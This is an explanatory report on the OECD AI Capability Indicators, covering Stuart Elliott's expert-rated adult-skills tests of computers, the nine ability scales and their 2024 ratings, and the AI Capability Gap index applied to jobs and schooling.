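# The OECD AI Capability Indicators and the Case for Rating AI Against Human Abilities

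## Stuart Elliott's test of computers on adult-skills questions

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that rate artificial intelligence (AI) against human abilities, from language to the manipulation of objects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy countries compare their policies and statistics, published a trial version in June 2025. It is meant for policymakers who need to know what AI can do but do not follow the technical literature. The scales come from the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), which wanted to know what people should still learn as machines take over more of what schools teach. CERI first tried to answer this in 2016, when Stuart Elliott, who later led the indicators project, showed computer scientists the questions from an adult-skills test and asked whether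 a computer could answer them.

The test was the Survey of Adult Skills, part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers among people aged 16 to 65, and its questions imitate daily life. GESIS, a German social-science institute, lists among its example tasks reading a medical leaflet, finding the best of several special offers and choosing a train connection from search results. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took the test between 2011 and 2018. The OECD, in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), explains the scoring. Questions and people share one 500-point scale, with six bands running from "below Level 1" to Level 5. A person in the middle of Level 2 has about a 67% chance of getting a Level 2 question right, with better odds on easier questions and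 worse odds on harder ones. (These PIAAC levels have no connection with the five levels of the later indicators.)

### Why Elliott used test questions

Economists who wanted to know which jobs computers might take over had usually asked experts about whole occupations. In the best-known example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used the pattern in the answers to predict the labels for the rest of a list of about 700. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Two later studies with OECD support used the same expert labels but looked at individual jobs, and estimated 9% and 14%.

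In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret attribute part of the problem to the material the experts had to judge. A one-line description of a work task gives little idea of how hard the task is, so each expert fills in the details differently. A test question is much more specific and, unlike a job description, comes with data on how well adults answer it.

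Computer scientists normally measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which they score and compare AI systems. Elliott used PIAAC as a benchmark in an unusual way, by collecting opinions about how a computer would do on the test rather than running a computer on it.

### The 2017 study

Eleven computer scientists met for two days in 2016. They included Ernest Davis of New York University, Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University and Moshe Vardi, and the group's fields included language processing, common-sense knowledge, computer vision and machine learning. Elliott found them through recommendations from other computer scientists and from social scientists who study AI's economic effects, so the group was well informed but not a representative sample of the field.

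The experts answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether computers could solve each question. They were rating a hypothetical system built with techniques already in the research literature, even if no business used them yet. They assumed that a research team could spend up to one year and USD 1 million adapting those techniques to the test.

One numeracy question asks people to count packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults can easily see the bottles, allow for what the packaging hides, and count them. A computer of that time could count easily, but the packaging kept it from recognising many of the bottles. The experts gave AI the lowest rating on this question, so a weakness in object recognition lowered the computer's numeracy score.

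Elliott averaged the experts' answers to each question, then averaged the results across questions. Suppose ten experts rate two questions. Six say Yes to the first, two say Yes to the second, and the rest say No. The questions score 60% and 20%, so the computer scores 40% overall. When the OECD repeated the study, its team also recounted the 2016 ratings by majority vote, as described in *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. Under that rule, a question counts as solved if most of the experts who gave a definite answer said Yes. The computer in the example solves one of the two questions and scores 50%. Majority scores are easier to interpret, but they ignore the minority's answers, and a single vote can decide whether a question counts as solved.

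By the majority count, computers in 2016 could answer 55% of the literacy questions: all of those at Level 1 and below, 71% at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. The numeracy score was about 80%. The OECD later described computers' overall performance across literacy, numeracy and problem solving as roughly that of an adult at Level 2.

PIAAC interviewers also ask people what they do in their jobs, so Elliott could sort workers by whether they used the skills every day as well as by proficiency. Elliott (2017) reported in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the skills every day at a proficiency that computers were "close to reproducing". Another 25% did not use them daily, and only 13% used them every day at a proficiency clearly above that of computers.

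The words "close to" matter because the 62% seems to describe workers whom computers might match within a decade, rather than workers they had already matched. In an article that accompanied the book, Elliott put computers close to Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, a level that 89% of adults do not exceed. According to an OECD note on the same study, about 30% of the workforce had skills at or below the level of computers at the time, a share that would rise to between 60% and 70% by 2026 under the experts' projections. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, blurred the distinction between current and future capabilities in his foreword to the book, where he wrote that two-thirds of workers used these skills at a level "on a par with that of computers".

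Elliott doubted that better schooling could close the gap. Among adults with tertiary education, only 21% were above the computer level in literacy and 23% in numeracy. Even in the countries with the highest shares, most graduates were at or below that level, with 37% above it in literacy in Japan and 36% in numeracy in Sweden. He concluded that the job prospects of most adults would come to depend on skills that PIAAC does not measure. His study did not test computers on those skills, which include common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement and social interaction. He also did not forecast employment, noting that new production technology often takes a decade or more to spread through an economy and sometimes never does.

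### The repeat of 2021 and 2022

Large language models arrived in 2018, and in 2021 Elliott's team at CERI repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy. Eleven experts, six of whom had taken part in 2016, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey. They used a scale from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can ...") in steps of 25 points, or answered "Don't know". Each expert then received their own ratings next to the group's averages, and the group spent four hours discussing the questions on which they had disagreed. This was a looser version of the Delphi method, in which repeated rounds of anonymous rating and feedback are meant to bring a panel towards agreement. None of the experts changed a rating after the discussion.

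In literacy the score rose from 55% to 80%. The experts now expected AI to solve 93% of the questions at Level 2 and around 70% at the levels above. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* gives an expected score of 50% for the average adult, 67% for an adult at Level 3 and 86% for one at Level 4. AI did best on questions that only require finding information in a text (94%) and worst on those that require evaluating it (44%), which adults also find hardest.

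Individual experts' scores for AI ranged from 46% to 100%. The difference between the two panels' average ratings has a p-value of 0.08, which the OECD calls significant although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The six people who served on both panels provide better evidence of a rise, because a change of membership cannot explain a change in their views. Their majority score went from 48% to 85%.

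Numeracy produced a result that nobody believed. The score fell by 14 percentage points, to 66%, as though computers had become worse at mathematics in five years. The six returning experts had moved in different directions, as the OECD figures for their average numeracy ratings show:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
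| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus still had faith in the technology, but he explained that in 2021 he was picturing a far more general system, one that could handle mathematical problems as flexibly as a person. Others on the panel had understood the task as rating narrow programs, each built for one question, and gave high marks. When the experts talked it over, they found they agreed that a set of narrow programs could solve the test and that a machine with general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

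The team tried to fix this by recruiting four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022. They received a fuller account of what PIAAC measures and had to describe one system for the whole test before rating it. They still disagreed, this time because the rules allowed a year of preparation. Research was moving so fast that some expected the necessary advances within that year, while others rated the techniques that already existed. Across all 15 experts, the majority on a numeracy question averaged 62%, compared with 78% for literacy. One vote often decided whether a numeracy question counted as solved, so the numeracy score is too unreliable to support any conclusion about progress.

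The experts' forecasts became more optimistic between the two studies. In 2016 three experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, expected that in 2026 computers would solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The numeracy figure was lower than the full panel's rating for 2016. In 2021 most of the panel expected AI to solve every question in both domains by 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the last ratings and before the OECD published them.

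### GPT on a school test

The OECD launched the 2023 report at a conference session called *ChatGPT, PISA and the Future of Education*, where it also presented early results of a more direct method. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD gave the questions to AI systems instead of asking experts to imagine how the systems would do.

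GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 85% and 84%. Both models did better than the average student in these subjects, but both did worse in mathematics. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of the mathematics questions and GPT-4 solved 40%, while students solved 51% on average.

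All of these numbers are for models that were replaced long ago, but the change of method lasted longer. Testing actual systems ended the disagreement over which hypothetical machine to rate, but it did not settle what a school test score means for a machine.

### Why the project moved beyond human tests

CERI had been working on that problem since 2019, when it launched the project Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills to extend Elliott's approach to the full range of human skills. Schleicher described the goal as a "PISA for AI". In October 2020 the project brought together psychologists and computer scientists to review the available tests of human ability, and their papers make up the volume the OECD published in 2021.

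Much of their doubt stems from the purpose of human tests. A test for adults is meant to tell adults apart, so its designers leave out what nearly every healthy adult can do, such as recognising a bottle, finding the way across a room or grasping the basic rules of the physical world. A machine may be unable to do these things, in which case its score means something different from a person's, as the bottle question had shown. Davis, in his chapter of the volume, identified time as one such gap in the AI of 2021, when many programs had only a superficial ability to deal with past, future and change.

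A high score can also mislead. A person who answers several dozen reading questions correctly can probably read other texts too, because both tasks use the same ability. But an AI system trained on one kind of task may pass the test and still fail on questions that differ only slightly, which computer scientists call overfitting. The OECD team acknowledged this risk in any test of AI and tried to reduce it by telling experts more about the skills behind the questions. Human tests also don't measure some things that AI systems do well, such as identifying which language a text is in or generating realistic images.

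The project kept using human tests at first. It surveyed a large group of experts about the PISA science questions and asked others whether AI could pass vocational examinations. It also planned to borrow tests from research on young children and animals, where psychologists examine the basic abilities that adult tests skip. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) continued the work, again with computer scientists and psychologists.

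The team meanwhile turned to the benchmarks and competitions that AI researchers use to test their own systems. These show what a machine does, but they also have gaps. Researchers build benchmarks for the problems they are currently working on, which leaves many workplace skills uncovered, and they have little reason to test what is far too easy or far too hard for existing systems. Neither source could cover the full range of skills alone. By 2023, according to the OECD's description of its plans, the team was looking for a way to condense the results of such tests into indicators that a policymaker could understand, and this led to the nine scales.

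## How experts built the nine scales and placed AI on them

CERI's team first decided to rate AI on basic human abilities rather than on tasks, the units into which economists who study automation usually divide jobs. A modern economy contains thousands of different tasks, and a single task may need several skills that AI has mastered to different degrees. There are far fewer basic abilities, and the team took them from psychology, as it explains in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the OECD's June 2025 report. The OECD calls the basic things people can do "abilities" and the basic things AI can do "capabilities".

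The result was nine domains. Six are mainly mental or social: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; and metacognition and critical thinking (roughly, judging one's own knowledge and reasoning). The other three are vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, which covers robots that carry out whole tasks in physical surroundings.

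A core group of 30 experts, mostly computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists, developed the scales, and a different author or team wrote each one. Kenneth Forbus, who co-wrote the problem-solving scale, and Arthur Graesser, who co-wrote the language scale, had both been on Elliott's 2016 panel. The project also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD (2025) left out of the beta release but included in a separate technical report.

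### From domains to levels

The scales generally combine several dimensions, which are different ways a task can be hard for AI. Some dimensions came directly from research on people. Christian Lebiere, who wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, started from the distinction in cognitive science between facts a person can state and skills a person can only perform. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi adapted two well-known theories of human creativity for the creativity scale. Elena Messina's dimensions for manipulation are closer to engineering. They cover the movements a task requires, the properties of the object, the surroundings, and constraints such as time limits.

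The authors then described five levels for each domain. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding web pages that match a search. At level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability, which the OECD calls human equivalence. The levels in between are meant to mark differences in kind, not just higher scores on the same test. The OECD gives these typical tasks for manipulation:

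| Level | Typical task for a robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from locations it has been taught into cases |
| 2 | Picking up toy blocks from a table and putting them in a container |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 5 | Helping a person get dressed |

Despite their low rating, AI systems at the bottom of the scales are often faster and more accurate than any human at what they do, though humans can do the same things. The scales do not yet cover capabilities that no human has, but the OECD may add them later.

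Next, the experts linked evidence about AI to the levels. They used benchmarks and competitions where they could, along with analyses of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Human tests such as PIAAC now served mainly as a source of ideas for new AI tests.

Twenty-five outside researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the work in late 2024. Some considered whether the whole framework was comprehensive, while others examined a single scale in their own field. Their comments led to revisions and to a list of limitations that the OECD published with the scales.

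### The ratings

The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, so they describe AI as it was two years ago. The table below lists the ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, with examples of the systems they are based on. Large language models (LLMs), the type of system that powers ChatGPT, appear in several rows.

| Domain | Rating | Example of a system at this level |
|---|---|---|
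| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems of high-end autonomous vehicles |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that follow explicit rules |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs |
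| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Autonomous delivery robots |

### How GPT-4o reached level 3 in language

The language scale has six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, the modalities it works in (such as text and speech), the number of languages it covers, and its capacity to use knowledge, to reason and to learn. The requirements around GPT-4o's rating, condensed from the OECD's level descriptions, are as follows:

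| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Grammatically correct language | Reliably correct meaning | Appropriate reading of context |
| Modality | Two modalities | Most modalities | All modalities |
| Languages | Those with the most data | A variety, some with modest data | A highly diverse set, some with little data |
| Knowledge | From one collection of texts | From several collections | On the scale of the web |
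| Reasoning | Basic problem solving | Some logic and social reasoning | Analysis of complex subjects |
| Learning | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Fine-tuning an existing model | Continuous learning without major redesign |

The experts put Apple's Siri at level 2, mainly because its knowledge and reasoning were weak. GPT-4o had broad knowledge of the world, worked in many languages and could improve through fine-tuning (further training on selected material). But the experts found that it could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, sometimes "hallucinated" (stated false information as fact), and did not learn while in use. They still put it at the bottom edge of level 3 because it met most of the other requirements.

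Some of these weaknesses concern levels above 3. Level 3 requires only fine-tuning, so a system that cannot learn in use falls short of a higher level. The OECD also connects hallucination with critical thinking, which the language scale does not require until level 5. Reasoning is therefore the clearest failure at level 3, but the OECD describes the requirement in two ways. The full scale requires "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", whereas the summary that accompanies the ratings describes level 3 systems as having "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". A policymaker who read only the summary would think GPT-4o was strong at reasoning, which the experts considered its main weakness.

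### How GPT-4o and a robot dog share level 2

Social interaction is harder to assess because people tend to see social understanding in machines that have none. Brian Scassellati, Ana Paiva and their co-authors used seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting: whether the system has a body, whether it remembers earlier encounters and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, dealing with emotions, perceiving other people and solving social problems.

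The experts placed both GPT-4o and AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory and was much better than AIBO at solving social problems, but it had no body, no sense of identity and only limited perception of other people. AIBO had a body, a basic identity and basic social perception.

AIBO and GPT-4o share a rating, but neither could replace the other. A lonely person would get little from AIBO if they wanted advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, or from GPT-4o if they wanted a pet that recognises them at the door. Someone deciding where to use the systems would need to know this difference, which the shared rating hides. Scoring each dimension separately would show it, but would replace one number with seven.

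### How much evidence supports each rating

The vision scale has some of the best evidence. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each one on the scale. Half were at level 2 and many others were at levels 1 and 3, while three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. They also rated 32 component capabilities, such as detecting an object or analysing its motion. A third of these were at level 2, and the rest were spread around it in a similar way.

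Both methods pointed to level 3 as the highest level at which AI vision was robust, but they are less independent than they appear. The authors deliberately sampled applications that worked fairly reliably, which suits a search for the best available performance but is less informative about the field as a whole. For the 32 components, they combined their own reading of the literature with a survey of computer scientists and answers from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers add little to the literature, since the model learned about computer vision from similar texts.

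Language also has many tests, so the experts had difficulty choosing among them. Researchers divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, and the experts reviewed major benchmarks for half of them. Researchers make benchmarks harder as systems improve, so a benchmark does not stay at one level.

For manipulation, Messina found 11 suitable benchmark tasks, all of which tested the lower levels. No benchmark covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. This gap has little effect on the 2024 rating, because nobody was claiming that robots could do upper-level tasks such as unloading any dishwasher as well as a person. It will matter more as robots improve, because the OECD will have no established test to show when they reach the upper levels.

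The evidence is thinner for social interaction and creativity, where the experts relied mostly on examples of existing systems. An example can show that a machine has done something once, but not how often it succeeds or how it compares with other machines on the same task. For robotic intelligence, the experts combined published research with workshops and interviews to find a consensus among researchers. Lebiere rated knowledge, learning and memory by studying how systems are designed, and so what they could in principle store, retrieve and learn. He and the OECD have proposed measures of actual performance for later use.

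The OECD acknowledges that the evidence is uneven and has announced several remedies. It opened an online repository where researchers can submit tests for its experts to review. It planned a workshop in 2026 to identify levels that lack good tests, and expected to start developing new ones in 2027. In the meantime, a panel of experts would answer monthly questions about capabilities that public benchmarks miss, modeled on the University of Chicago's regular surveys of a panel of economists. The panel would give the OECD more opinions, but the disagreements in the PIAAC studies suggest that the questions will also need to be very precise.

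### What an AI system must do to reach a level

The OECD gives two versions of its rating rule. In the chapter that presents the ratings, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described at a level. In the chapter on method, a rating means that AI can reproduce "all aspects of the capability" up to that level, although any particular system may lack some of them.

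The two can be reconciled by reading the second as a statement about AI as a whole. GPT-4o and AIBO could then jointly provide everything at level 2 of social interaction even though each lacks part of it. This reading is harder to apply to language, because LLMs were the best language systems available and, by the experts' account, still reasoned poorly. They reached level 3 because "most aspects" was enough, and a strict requirement for all aspects could have put them at level 2.

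Under either version, the best system of any type sets the rating, as the project team states in *From PISA to AI*, an OECD article published with the scales. Google's AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, earned level 3 in creativity because its strategies surprised human players. LLMs were typically at level 2 because their output stayed close to what people had already written. In problem solving, older "symbolic" programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts, reached level 2. LLMs could understand problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but they were so unreliable that the experts put them at level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle.

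A practical argument for this rule is that a company that needs to schedule deliveries can buy a planning program, so it doesn't matter to the company that a chatbot would do the job badly. But no single system had all nine ratings. AlphaZero, for example, cannot hold a conversation, and an LLM on its own would have rated lower than the published level in both creativity and problem solving. The ratings therefore overstate what a single system could do in a job that requires several capabilities at once. The OECD recognises part of this problem, noting that narrow capabilities may be hard to combine in one general system.

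The winning systems are also a doubtful fit for their levels. Level 3 of the creativity scale includes integrating ideas from different domains, and its sample tasks include winning video games with unexpected strategies and arguing successfully in a political debate. AlphaZero can do something like the first task, but it cannot debate. On the problem-solving scale, the level 1 description mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which fairly summarizes what the planning programs at level 2 do. Some of the other symbolic programs fit level 2 better, because they trace how a system could move from one state to another.

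For vision, the OECD was stricter. Three of the sampled applications had reached level 4, but it kept the rating at 3 because no system performed reliably enough at that level. Yet the sample had been chosen for relatively robust performance, and in creativity a single program was enough to set the rating. There is a smaller discrepancy in metacognition, where the full description puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" but the summary table gives only level 2. The OECD has promised more consistent benchmarks and better handling of overlapping capabilities, but its published plans do not include a common rule for deciding when a system has reached a level.

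### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

The experts placed AI at one of two adjacent levels on all nine scales, although the scales cover very different capabilities. The OECD attributes this to how the experts built the scales. They listed the main steps in each field, from its early successes to a hypothetical machine with the full human ability, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. This made AI likely to land near the middle of every scale, however far it had progressed.

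A rating depends partly on where the experts drew the lines between levels. If they had divided past progress in language into four levels and left one for everything still missing, GPT-4o would have been rated level 4. The ratings of 3 for vision and 2 for manipulation therefore do not show how much closer AI is to human vision than to human dexterity. Comparisons within a scale are safer. If the manipulation rating rises to 3, robots will have gained a specific ability, such as handling delicate or slippery objects that they could not handle before.

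The experts ordered the remaining steps differently across the scales, as their treatment of hallucination shows. In the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, AI overcomes hallucination at level 5. The language scale also leaves critical thinking until level 5, but the metacognition scale requires a system to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. A single technical advance could therefore count as a middle step in one domain and as part of human equivalence in two others. The OECD says these differences reflect the experts' views of how hard the problem will be to fix, and that it may need to harmonise the scales.

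The OECD also expects many AI researchers to disagree with its ratings and how it divided the levels, and has invited them to propose changes. The first regular update was due at the beginning of 2026, with new benchmark results and a review of the latest research. If the level descriptions stay the same, ratings can rise as AI improves, and the clustering should gradually disappear. If the OECD rewrites them to make the nine scales more consistent, it will have to rate the 2024 systems again to show how much of any change in the ratings comes from better AI.

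## How the ratings are applied to jobs and schools

To apply the scales to a job, the OECD compares the levels the job requires with the levels AI has reached. The closer the match, the higher the job's "exposure" to AI. In May 2026 the OECD published this comparison for about 900 occupations. Its plans for schools start from the same idea, since teaching is a job and most students will eventually have jobs.

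### Capabilities or tasks

Most measures of exposure start from tasks because, according to the research brief *Workers exposure to AI*, technologies replace or support particular tasks rather than whole jobs. The OECD calls the task-based approach a major innovation in labour economics, but considers lists of thousands of tasks a poor way to explain AI's progress to policymakers.

A short list of capabilities is also easier to keep up to date. If AI's vision rating rises from 3 to 4, the OECD can recalculate every occupation's exposure from that one change, whereas an economist who rates individual tasks has to reconsider each one that involves seeing.

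CERI had tried rating tasks directly. In July 2022 it gave 12 experts descriptions, varying in length and detail, of 13 assignments from different occupations and asked whether AI could carry them out. In September experts rated the same tasks again, this time by the capabilities each one required, which the OECD expected would help them generalise.

Tasks are also hard to match with what people do with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey of US workers with three sets of chatbot logs, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, that other researchers had sorted by task. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. In the OpenAI data, more than 15% of conversations counted as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET, a US government database of jobs, lists that task. A lawyer who asks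 a chatbot to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but the software that sorts the logs usually has only the text, not the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues suggest that chat data may suit a framework built around basic activities, which would be closer to the OECD's approach.

The task approach is better at showing differences within an occupation. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises existing indices for treating each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks. One solicitor may write standard leases all day while another argues in court, but a single profile for "lawyer" gives both the same exposure. A single profile can also exaggerate the gap between what AI can do and what a job requires. If a job needs top-level social skills for one hour a week, its profile may show a large gap even though AI could do most of the remaining work.

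The OECD can use both approaches, because its scales can rate the demands of a task as well as those of an occupation. It has started with occupations, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists task-level analysis as one possible extension.

### How the AI Capability Gap index works

The OECD outlined the method in its June 2025 introductory report. People who know the jobs would first judge the levels required for a representative sample of occupations and tasks. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would then extend these judgements to the other occupations and tasks in O*NET and in ESCO, a European counterpart. Software would therefore estimate most of the required levels, and the accuracy of those estimates would depend on how well the sample covered different kinds of work.

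An OECD conference session in April 2026, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), introduced a database built on the scales. On 26 May, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) introduced the AI Capability Gap index. The index covers all nine scales, and a lower value means that AI is closer to what an occupation requires.

The simplest formula that fits the reported results is a sum:

**Gap index = the sum, over the nine scales, of max(0, required level − AI's rating)**

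When AI exceeds a requirement, the gap counts as zero, so good vision cannot make up for poor social skills. The results suggest that the gaps are added together, because the highest reported values are around 6 and a plain average of gaps on five-level scales could not exceed 4. The OECD may give some scales more weight than others.

The introductory report uses a teacher to show how the calculation would work. One of a teacher's tasks in O*NET is adapting lessons and materials to different students. The OECD tentatively judged that this requires level 5 in language, to explain things clearly to students from different backgrounds, and level 5 in social interaction, to build rapport and respond to emotions. It put problem solving at level 4, because the teacher has to work out what is keeping a student from understanding. The gaps below use the beta ratings of November 2024.

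| Scale | Required level | AI's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These three gaps add up to 7, more than the 5.8 reported for education occupations across all nine scales. The example may explain part of the difference, since it is one of a teacher's harder tasks and the occupation group includes less demanding jobs. The OECD may also have lowered the requirements after its first attempt, used newer ratings or combined the gaps differently.

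The age of the ratings affects every result. The OECD describes the index as a comparison with "current" AI and intends it to help assess AI's effects over the next 5 to 10 years. If the index used the beta ratings, it reflected AI as it was 18 months before the paper came out, and the true gaps were probably smaller.

The OECD's technical report had already proposed an "AI Catch-Up Index", which also linked the scales to data on occupations. It was meant to show which human abilities are most open to automation, whereas the Gap index compares whole occupations.

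### Which occupations are closest to AI

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, an article from the financial trade press, reports these values for groups of occupations:

| Occupation group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
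| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Digital Watch gives the same order for the four groups with the smallest gaps. Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters are among the occupations with the largest gaps.

If the index is a plain sum of gaps from the beta ratings, a job that required level 5 on every scale would score 23. Even community and social service scores only 6.4, so modest progress in AI could change the results considerably. According to Wealth Professional, raising AI's cognitive ratings by one level would extend high exposure to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. In a plain sum, that rise would lower an occupation's score by one point for each cognitive scale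 on which it requires more than AI can do. Gaps in physical abilities would not change, so a firefighter's score would fall less than that of a worker whose gaps are all cognitive.

The low scores for production and food preparation are harder to interpret. Suppose a kitchen job requires level 4 in manipulation, where the beta rating is 2, and nothing beyond AI's reach on the other scales. Its gap would be only 2, but a robot that cannot handle slippery food cannot do the job. For a clerical job with the same total, AI might be one level short on two scales but already able to do far more of the work. The OECD stresses that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. The total does not show this difference, so anyone using the index also needs the nine separate gaps. Adding the gaps also treats a level as the same distance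 on every scale, but the experts did not design the scales that way.

The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of automation or job losses. AI's effects on jobs will also depend on what it costs to adopt, how firms organise work, what regulators allow and what people want machines to do. Wealth Professional repeats this caution, but its opening sentence says the index identifies workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk".

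### Exposure and what has happened so far

The survey by Bick and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows how closely earlier exposure scores match actual use. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed US workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation. The workers marked which tasks they regularly did and which they used generative AI for.

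Exposure scores accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, depending on the score. Use was highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their high scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or weaker technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy often used it more than their scores suggested.

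Clerical work has the smallest gap in the OECD's index, but the results from Bick and colleagues are a reason to doubt that clerks will be the first to feel AI's effects. The results don't refute the index, which the study did not test. The survey measures how often workers get help from AI, and a company that automates its invoices completely may have no billing clerk left to report using a chatbot.

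The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, draws on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries and finds no widespread job displacement. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount, and most expected no such reductions in the near future. The index looks 5 to 10 years ahead, so it could still prove a good guide to where job losses eventually occur.

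The same surveys suggest that AI poses a larger risk to people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and employees of large firms. An index of occupations cannot show differences by career stage or firm size, because it gives every bookkeeper the same score, regardless of experience or employer. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* suggests that beginners may be vulnerable because AI often raises the output of less experienced workers the most, so a firm may be able to maintain its output while hiring fewer new people.

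Hiring can also rise in work that is highly exposed to AI. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the US investment firm LPL Financial, pointed to diagnostic imaging centres, which were hiring in the US payroll figures for April 2026 because lower costs had increased demand for scans. Many people had expected these centres to cut staff as AI took over more of the analysis. Demand for bookkeeping, however, had fallen. Roach's examples cover only two industries, but they show why a capability gap alone cannot predict employment.

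### Teaching and learning goals

AI could change schools in two ways, according to the OECD's introductory report. It could take over some of what teachers do, such as giving feedback, and leave them more time for mentoring and motivating students. It could also change what students need to learn, if machines can do much of what school prepares them for. Elliott raised the second possibility in 2017, when he found that only 13% of workers used the skills in PIAAC every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

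The scales would show which teaching tasks AI could technically perform. For each occupation, the OECD would then ask workers, training providers and AI experts whether society wants AI to do a task, whether a suitable system exists or is in development, and how people would have to adjust. Short scenarios would describe the results. In the OECD's sample scenario, AI is halfway up the problem-solving scale when a pandemic breaks out. It detects the outbreak and runs experiments in robotic laboratories, while people direct the response and make the ethical decisions. The OECD adapted this scenario from a 2019 roadmap for AI research, so it is an example of the format and not a finding from the scales.

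The report suggests that goals such as creativity and ethical judgement may become more important. The ratings give little support for choosing creativity, since the experts rated AI at level 3 in creativity and level 2 in social interaction. Levels on different scales are not strictly comparable, but nothing in the ratings suggests that people will keep their advantage longest in creativity.

*Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (Fuster Rabella, 2025), a CERI working paper published in November, examines learning goals more closely and begins with the pocket calculator. Critics in the 1970s feared that students would stop learning arithmetic. About a fifth of US middle school students had access to calculators in mathematics classes in 1986, and 81% did by 1992. Teachers could then spend less time on long calculations and more on reasoning. A later national assessment found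 no significant link between calculator use and scores in grade 4. In grade 8, students in classes that used calculators more often tended to do better, although stronger classes may have used them more.

Fuster Rabella asks whether writing lessons could change in a similar way. Writing involves transcription (handwriting, spelling and punctuation) and composition (planning, organising and revising ideas). Young students who dictate produce longer and better texts than those who write by hand, because transcription takes up much of their attention. If AI handled transcription, schools could spend more time on ideas and on writing for different readers. But the dictation studies compare texts, so they do not show that children who never learn to spell become good writers.

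There are also reasons to keep teaching transcription. Spelling helps children recognise words when they read, and people often clarify an idea by working out how to phrase it. Fuster Rabella replies that discussion and other activities can develop some of the same abilities, and that schools have long taught reading and writing separately. AI also goes further than a calculator because it can help with composition, and students may leave the thinking to it.

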